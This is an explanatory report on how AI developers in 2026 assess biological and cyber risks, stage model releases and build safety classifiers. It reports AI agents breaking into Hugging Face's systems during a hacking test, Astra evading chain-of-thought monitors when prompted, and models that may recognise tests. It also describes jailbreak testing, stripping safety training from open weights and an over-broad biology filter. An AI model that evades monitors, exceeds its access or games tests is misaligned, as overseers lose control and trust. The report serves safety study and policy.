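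OpenAI and Anthropic both compare their models with tools from a fixed date. OpenAI's lower biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher one gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A fixed date avoids the weakness of marginal risk as a measure, which is that the baseline rises with every release. A model can therefore cross a threshold even if a competitor already offers the same help.

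Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 because it can't be confident that they haven't. For these models, it commits to using safety classifiers, controlling who is exempt from them, continuing to search for jailbreaks, and securing the weights against theft. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. The policy also contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

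On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for a model called Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI went on to release it. The Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, since employees or thieves could misuse an unreleased model. Anthropic also tests its models for dangerous cybersecurity abilities and limits those abilities in the public versions.

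### Significant uplift without crossing the next threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. In September it judged that the newer Mythos 5.1 remains below CB-2. Both assessments can be true because a model can help an attacker a great deal without replacing an expert.

Suppose, for illustration, that a well-funded team has a 2% chance of developing a new weapon alone, 6% with the model and 30% with a world-leading specialist. The model triples the team's chance of success but still helps far less than the specialist would. Anthropic drew this distinction when it released Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions. It wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but was below CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

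Mythos 5.1 is only modestly more capable in biology than Mythos 5, and Anthropic found that it still had the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5 below the threshold. It rarely has original ideas, tends to develop whatever the user proposes instead of pointing out that the proposal is poor, and sometimes misstates what published research found. OpenAI reports something similar about GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two leading experts in pandemic science who tested the model without safeguards and found it weak at coming up with new biological threats.

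The independent review agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, but criticizes how much this conclusion depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The tabletop exercise is also some evidence against the conclusion, since generalists with the model produced plans about as good as those of specialists. But the exercise covered only planning, and ordinary specialists are easier to match than the few hundred leading ones that the threshold refers to.

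The judgment also depends on the wording of the threshold. Anthropic revised CB-2 on May 26, 2026, shortly before it released Fable 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But assisting a team is a much lower bar than the revised bar of replacing a world-leading specialist. A model that can significantly help well-resourced attackers might well have crossed the earlier threshold.

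The CB-2 judgment matters less in practice because Anthropic has already given Mythos 5 and 5.1 broader biology safeguards than its weaker models, without declaring that either has crossed the threshold.

### What outside testers found in GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside testers can help because a developer's own staff may overlook a weakness or be reluctant to find one just before a launch. For example, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. One version had its biological safety classifiers turned off, so SecureBio could test whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests.

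In a test of whether an AI agent will help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' security checks, this version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models refused all of them in the same setup. The newer model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued, but a user could still have applied its advice to the dangerous sequence.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. With the classifiers off, the updated model refused every request on the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

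Every version with the full safeguards blocked all of these requests, so the weakness would not have exposed the public directly. The model's own refusals matter when someone gets past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or when the developer turns the classifiers off for a vetted user. A model that scores perfectly on one test may still answer other kinds of dangerous requests. On a broader set of questions, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an earlier OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

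### Whether the testers had enough time and access

SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for three working weeks before its final report, but had the updated versions for only the last week. Earlier reviews had less time. SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and two outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

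Three weeks was enough time to run question sets, find a gap in the refusals and check the repair, but not to run a laboratory trial, in which the participants' work alone might take eight weeks. If the final report had revealed another serious problem, OpenAI would have had only four days, including a weekend, to fix it or postpone the launch. Developers could allow more time for slow tests by starting them on an earlier version of the model while they finish the new one.

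The quality of testing depends as much on testers' access to the model as on the time they have. With black-box access, testers can send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of its internal workings, and white-box access lets them see everything and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues, who use these terms, argue that deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but takes up more of the developer's staff time and increases the risk of leaks.

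The tests SecureBio describes need only black-box access, although that access was much more useful with the safeguards off. The tests can't show what a thief could do by retraining stolen weights. Charnock and colleagues think white-box access might suit models whose abilities have jumped, or whose release depends on the test results. SecureBio saw no such jump in biology between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so black-box access was defensible this time.

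Mythos 5.1 seems to have had less outside scrutiny in this area. Anthropic let outside testers examine other risks but, according to the independent review, disclosed no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risks. An assessor could have checked Anthropic's conclusion without running new tests, by reading its unpublished evidence and questioning its staff.

### From uplift to expected attacks

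Even perfect knowledge of uplift would not show how large the risk is, because that also depends on how many people try. Suppose 50 people a year attempt some kind of attack, and a model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% (invented numbers). Then

expected successes without the model = 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year

expected successes with the model = 50 × 0.003 = 0.15 a year

The model adds 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success within a decade rises from 39% to 78%. Even an uplift of only 0.2 percentage points would matter if each success could kill thousands of people.

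The next table varies one input at a time, again with invented ranges.

| Input | Value in the example | Possible range | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | 5–500 | 0.01–1 |
| Success rate without the model | 0.1% | 0.01–1% | 0.01–1 |
| Factor by which the model multiplies that rate | 3 | 1.4–10 | 0.02–0.45 |

The number of attempts and the success rate without the model matter most here because their ranges are the widest. Estimating expected deaths also requires the number of deaths per successful attack, which matters more than any other input because it could be anywhere from ten to ten million.

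None of these inputs is well known. People who plan such attacks hide them, and many give up before anyone notices. Successes are too rare to yield a reliable rate. Even if researchers knew of 100 attempts and all had failed, the true success rate could be as high as 3%, which is 30 times the figure in the example. A trial could not measure the success rate either, because detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would take about 7,800 people in each group, according to the sample-size formula used for the Kenyan clinics. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80. The number of deaths would depend on the weapon and on how quickly the authorities responded.

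The inputs also affect one another. A model that makes an attack look feasible may persuade more people to try. If attempts doubled to 100 a year, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.15 to 0.3.

The calculation helps compare countermeasures even when the numbers are poor. In the original example, halving the number of attempts would prevent 0.075 attacks a year, while removing all of the model's help would prevent 0.1. Police work that deters attackers may therefore prevent nearly as many attacks as a perfect safeguard.

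### The skeptical case

Skeptics say that information is not what stops people from making biological weapons. An attacker also needs materials, hands-on skill and the wish to kill many people, and a chatbot supplies none of them. The laboratory trial supports this view, since more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the central tasks, with or without AI, even though the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. If the chance of completing even one necessary step stays close to zero, so does the chance of completing the attack, however much AI helps with the other steps.

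This argument is strong for beginners, at least with 2025 models. It is weaker for trained people who already have a laboratory, because their obstacles may be logistics or gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields, and the experts found Mythos 5.1 helpful with both. Some of these people may also intend to cause harm. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

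Hands-on skill may also become less of a barrier as machines take over laboratory work. The GPT-6.2 system card, as Turner quotes it, describes a simulation in which the model had to run a several-week laboratory project, operating instruments and recovering from mistakes without human guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

The skeptical argument hardly applies to cyberattacks. A hacker needs no rare materials or manual skill, plenty of criminals already have a financial motive, and an AI agent can carry out much of the attack itself. Assessors can also test nearly the whole task by letting the model attack real programs on isolated computers, so they have to guess much less about cybersecurity than about biology.

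### Persuasion

Researchers can also test persuasion on the real task. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Covert persuasion seems to be much harder than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. A propagandist with a good model may therefore find it harder to get people into an argument than to persuade them once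 they are in one.

AI companies have not settled how to treat the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI tracks risks in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anthropic, by contrast, has a threshold for harmful manipulation. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with that threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people the model tried to influence were simulated.

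## Deciding how widely to release a model

A developer that finds dangerous abilities in a model can still let some people use it. The options run from keeping the model inside the company to publishing its weights. Wider release benefits more people but leaves the developer with less control. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model that was unusually good at hacking, then sold it to the public with safeguards. The benefit of such a delay depends mostly on how quickly defenders can use it.

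### From internal use to downloadable weights

| Who can use the model | Who benefits | What the developer can monitor | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | The developer, and others through what its staff produce | Everything, if it logs its own use | Yes |
| Government testers | Officials preparing for the model's abilities | Most use, unless the tests are secret | Yes |
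| Selected partners | Organizations the developer picks, and their customers | All use of its service | Yes, except for what partners have learned |
| Vetted applicants | Professionals who can prove who they are | The same, across many more accounts | Yes, one account at a time |
| The public, with safeguards | Most people who can pay | The same, but mostly by automated means | Partly |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Almost nothing | No |

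Public access is only partly reversible because a developer can shut down the service but can't take back the answers the model has already given. Some of those answers may be working attacks, and competitors may have used others to train their own models. Withdrawal also hurts honest customers, as it did in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models.

One model can be at several of these stages at once. Staff may use it without restrictions while vetted security teams get a version with fewer safeguards than the public one.

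### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few believable paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

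Little misuse appeared after the full release either, so the delay was probably not what prevented it. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Other people could also copy the model, and in August 2019 two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model three months before OpenAI released the original. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, said at the time that the staged release was not very useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

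*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarizes the work of two later writers who generalized this precedent. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release, described a gradient from fully closed to fully open, where each step toward openness gives up some control. Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, which lets developers enforce rules, watch for abuse and cut off users. Every stage of GPT-2's release had let people download a model, but with structured access a developer can widen access for years without publishing the weights.

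GPT-2's release is weak evidence about the risk of releasing today's models, because GPT-2 could not find a flaw in a web browser and was of little use to attackers.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and refused to release it publicly until it had better safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model could find tens of thousands of software flaws that even the best human bug hunters would struggle to find. Unlike earlier models, it could also write exploits, or working attacks on those flaws.

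Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain essential software, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries.

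On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. Eighteen days later it released one. Anthropic said that its new safeguards were robust enough, and that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any request. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress toward one in a short first test. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, so its change of mind was less abrupt than the dates suggest, but it still shows how quickly a developer's judgment of readiness can change.

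In June, Anthropic released one model with two sets of safeguards. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got the same model under the name Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8, so most users got nearly the full model. The safeguards affected biologists much more, because Anthropic chose to release Fable sooner with safeguards that were too broad.

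Anthropic has kept this split since then. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the split for the 5.1 models, released in September. The 5.2 models followed in November.

### What OpenAI required before releasing Astra

Astra, the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, broke out of a well-protected browser in the company's tests and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

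OpenAI requires safeguards while it develops a Critical model, even if it does not plan to release the model. In August, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The rules covered isolated test environments, limited network access, stronger protection of the weights, and automated monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions.

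OpenAI already had reason to worry about its own tests, because earlier in the summer its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It paused larger training runs for future versions for longer and restarted the main one on August 28.

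For Astra's release, OpenAI wanted protection against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. It trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and on stricter limits for suspicious accounts. A small group of testers got access to the advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and defenders were to get access later through a program called Daybreak Blue.

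OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that one safeguard had become weaker. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI went ahead mainly because Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a sensible reason, but the evidence comes from tests that a more capable model may learn to recognize.

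Anthropic gave defenders two months with Mythos Preview before the public got anything similar. OpenAI gave defenders hardly any head start with Astra and relied on its safeguards to keep attackers from using the model's strongest abilities.

### When a head start protects defenders

Suppose defenders who get a restricted model need D months to fix the exposed systems, and an equally capable open-weight model arrives after L months. Attackers can then use the open model, so

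months of exposure = D − L, or zero if D is less than L

Restricting a model's release fully protects vulnerable systems only if defenders can secure them before attackers get the model. If defenders need nine months and attackers get the model after six, the systems are exposed for three months. That is still better than the nine months of exposure if attackers had the model from the first day.

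Restriction compares less favorably if it slows the defenders down. With a public release, every hospital and small software company could look for flaws in its own systems. If this cut D from 9 months to 2, a public release would leave systems exposed for two months and a restricted one for three. Restriction therefore shortens the exposure only if it delays repairs by less than L months. Developers can try to avoid this choice by releasing the model publicly with safeguards, but the safeguards also block some of the defenders' work.

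L can also end early, for example if a thief steals the weights, a jailbreak spreads, or another company sells a similar model with weaker safeguards.

### How long repairs take

For a single flaw in well-maintained software, D can be short. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Organizations then have to install the patch, which took a median of 43 days for critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The two steps add up to about two months, although half of the organizations take longer to install patches and the two-week average may leave out flaws that nobody has patched yet.

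The backlog is a much bigger problem. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers had patched 629, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these because it could not write and send reports fast enough. Anthropic sent its other reports without an outside check.

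In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard about two months earlier. Maintainers are therefore patching roughly 100 a month, and the remaining 4,458 would take more than three and a half years at that rate. That estimate overstates the danger, since many reports are recent and some are probably mistaken. Many of the flaws are also less serious than Claude rated them. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

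Garrity, who works for a security company, also found that Anthropic's own figures were inconsistent, since its detailed ledger showed only 202 fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier had made a similar complaint in June, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a decent reason for some of the secrecy, because details of an unpatched flaw help attackers. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can check the details later.

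Companies that fix their own code have moved faster than the volunteers. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counts about 1,550 serious flaws that major organizations published in June, over three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The head start has probably made large, well-staffed software projects a good deal safer, but it has helped other projects much less.

### How soon an open-weight equivalent arrives

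Estimates of L vary with the test.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

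AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with older closed models. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6–10 months for most of 2025, so defenders' lead time has been shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the October figure, which is for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The figure for general ability also comes from Epoch AI.

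Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?* finds that they lag further behind on tests whose questions are secret. A cautious planner should still use the shorter estimates of the lag, because preparing for attackers too late does more harm than preparing too early.

With a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due in October or early November 2026. It may take longer, because Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will repeat that jump. Even seven more months would not be enough to clear the open-source backlog at the current pace.

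Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten L. It requires many answers, so a model that only 200 organizations can use is harder to distill than one that anyone can buy. Fable 5 has a classifier that sends suspected distillation requests to the older model.

Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been building such models since 2021. If that is right, blocking distillation would give defenders some time, but perhaps not much.

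### The PHP flaws and the danger of publishing a fix

Attackers do not always have to wait for an equally strong model. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026).

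News of the PHP2Shell vulnerability had leaked early, and many website owners feared that attackers using AI would break in before the sites were repaired. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK wrote in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by October 26, but that nobody had reported mass attacks.

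The leak cut the defenders' head start to days at most, regardless of how far open-weight models lagged behind. Some sites limited access to protect themselves until they could install the fix. Five days without mass attacks is a good sign, but it does not show whether these precautions prevented them.

Even if nobody leaks a flaw, publishing the fix can reveal it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A researcher at the security company Dream told Axios that one attacker had needed only nine hours to exploit a critical flaw after it became public. With open-source software, the most dangerous period may therefore begin when the maintainers publish the fix. To benefit from a head start, defenders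 have to shorten the time between a fix's publication and its installation, for example with automatic updates.

### What a delay costs

Holding a model back also does harm, because people go without its benefits. In an example with invented numbers, public access is worth $300 million a month, and each month without good safeguards carries a 10% chance of an attack that does $5 billion of damage. The expected harm is therefore $500 million a month. A release to partners brings 20% of the benefit, or $60 million a month, and 2% of the harm, or $10 million a month.

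| Release | Net benefit per month if the chance of an attack is 10% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | $0 | $0 |
| Selected partners | $50 million | $59 million |
| Public, without good safeguards | −$200 million | $250 million |

At the higher risk, keeping the model with partners for two months while building safeguards is worth $500 million more than releasing it immediately, but at the lower risk it is worth $382 million less. The two options break even at a monthly risk of about 5%, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

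Good safeguards change the result more than a long delay does. If they stop 90% of the harm and block 5% of the benefit, a public release is worth $235 million a month even at the higher risk, and each further month of partner-only access costs $185 million. The case for waiting weakens further once an equivalent open-weight model is available, because attackers can use that instead and a longer delay mostly keeps the model from honest users.

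The calculation treats a dollar of benefit like a dollar of damage. Someone who thinks that an attack on hospitals or a power grid is much worse than its repair bill should give the damage several times as much weight, which would justify a longer delay. A developer also has a financial reason to underestimate the risk, because it loses sales by waiting, while other people suffer most of the damage from an attack.

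### The case for open weights

People who run a model on their own computers can keep their data private, and no company can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. A clinic that relied on Fable 5 would have had to find a replacement in June, while one with a downloaded model could have carried on.

Open models are often cheaper too. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. With DeepSeek V4-Pro it cost $1.19, although that model did not get as far. Researchers can also study and alter an open model's inner workings, and some safety research depends on this.

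Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says Delangue's claim is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

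Supporters also describe open models as public goods, which many people can share without using them up. An open license alone does not make a model a public good. In the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University points out that people without data, computers or trained staff may be unable to use a model even if it is free to download. No AI system has yet met the formal standard for digital public goods.

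### The case against, and staged openness

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that others can then remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large Meta model for under $200 of computing. Anyone can share the altered version, so a safety test of the original is a poor guide to the models people end up using. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

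OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. This commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence. AISI, which sells no models, also says that openly releasing models with dangerous abilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk.

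Several proposals try to keep most of the benefits. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Models for learning would be open to anyone, stronger research models would require registration, and the most capable would be available only to vetted organizations through a controlled service. A model's ability, autonomy, field of use and purpose would each suggest a tier, and the strictest would apply. An independent body, rather than the developer, would assign the tier.

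A developer can also offer a model as a service first and publish the weights later. Z.ai promised to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after opening the service, which is probably too short a time to learn much. Suppose three months of service-only use had a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would cost $5 billion, and that open weights were worth an extra $50 million a month (again, invented numbers). Waiting three months would cost $150 million and avoid an expected loss of $500 million.

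Under all of these proposals, one developer can still publish a model that another considers too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for such decisions, and a rule in one country does not bind a company in another. But even a partial agreement would lengthen L if it included the few companies that make the strongest open models.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

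In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November on conversations with more than two dozen sources. According to them, many employees at the leading companies no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. It is hard to tell how widespread these doubts are because the sources are anonymous and outsiders can't examine the models.

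One suggestion is that companies keep such models internal and sell only products made with their help, for example in science and mathematics. Anthropic already uses a model that it does not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains experimental models it never intends to release.

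Restricting a model to internal use prevents most misuse by outsiders, but thieves, dishonest employees and the model's own unauthorized actions remain a danger. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

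The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's reply, since Mills attributes it to unreleased models. Keeping a model internal also wastes the company's head start, because competitors keep catching up while defenders elsewhere can't use the model. A company can reduce this problem by using the model on defenders' behalf, as Anthropic did when it scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, though the maintainers would still have to fix what it found.

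## Blocking dangerous requests from the general public

A developer that opens a powerful model to everyone has to find a handful of dangerous requests among millions of harmless ones. No single safeguard finds them all, so developers train the model to decline such requests, run separate classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and sometimes pass flagged requests to a weaker model. It is hard to make these safeguards strict without driving away honest users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its biology filter blocked even questions about mitochondria, and the company needed two months to narrow it.

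### The layers of protection

The first layer is training that rewards the model for refusing dangerous requests. This adds no running cost, but results can vary between versions. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused far fewer DNA-order requests than its predecessors. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models and accepted unproven claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5.

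The second layer consists of safety classifiers, separate systems whose only job is to catch dangerous requests. A trick that works on the main model may not work on them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model on jailbreak attempts kept out of the classifiers' training data. The model refused 14% of them on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. If a model declines 90% of dangerous requests, its classifier catches 99%, and the two make unrelated mistakes, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets through. In practice, the same disguise may fool both, so the share that gets through is probably higher.

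The third layer is what happens after a classifier flags a request. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to a weaker Claude model instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. For companies that connect their own software to Fable 5, the default is to block the request and give a reason, but they can choose to use the weaker model instead. Fable 5 also keeps an older, narrower classifier that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons outright.

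A classifier can block dangerous requests only in the traffic it screens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month gap in screening that ended in April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models produced some 133 million exchanges that the bioweapon classifiers did not screen. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

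### How to build a classifier

The developer starts by writing a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons example, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without a permitted list, the classifier tends to block too much. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight classifier developed outside Anthropic, also names legitimate settings such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims.

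Experts then review the rules, because a software engineer may not know which laboratory methods every biology student learns and which matter mainly for dangerous work. Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company when it rewrote Fable 5's biology rules.

Next, the developer turns the rules into training examples. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safeguards write requests for every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed the cases where the first had still refused. The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples and added known and newly generated jailbreaks, so that the classifier would learn more than a list of English keywords. They also included ordinary harmless requests, collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. The most useful harmless examples are probably those closest to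 the boundary with harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses harmless examples that share a topic and vocabulary with a dangerous request but have a different purpose, such as a doctor asking how to recognize a poisoning.

The developer uses these examples to train a language model, usually a small one, to tell the two kinds apart. A classifier that checks answers has to work while the main model is still writing. After each token (a word or part of one), it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if

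P(complete answer is harmful | text so far) > cut-off

A low cut-off catches more dangerous answers but also stops more harmless ones.

### Testing for both kinds of error

A classifier can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one, so a developer has to measure both errors. To look for misses, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break an early version of their classifier by getting answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. In over 3,000 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported attempt seemed to succeed, but only because a software error kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised a flag.

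The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many answers. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests at random. Someone who needs answers to five such requests, with one try at each, would get all five once in ten billion attempts. With a universal jailbreak, the same person could get all five on the first attempt, so a low average miss rate offers little protection if such a jailbreak exists.

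The two best-known results in a paper by Sharma and colleagues come from different versions of a classifier. The earlier version withstood 3,000 hours of human attacks but refused far more requests than the later one, which they tested with automated attacks. To measure wrongly blocked requests, they ran the later version on real traffic to Claude, where it raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

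A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both the refusals and the computation required. Its classifier reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A first check that needs little computation examines all traffic, using signals from inside the main model, and passes anything suspicious to a stricter second check. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check because it never blocks anyone. The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic and used a fortieth as much computation as the single large classifier the researchers had started with.

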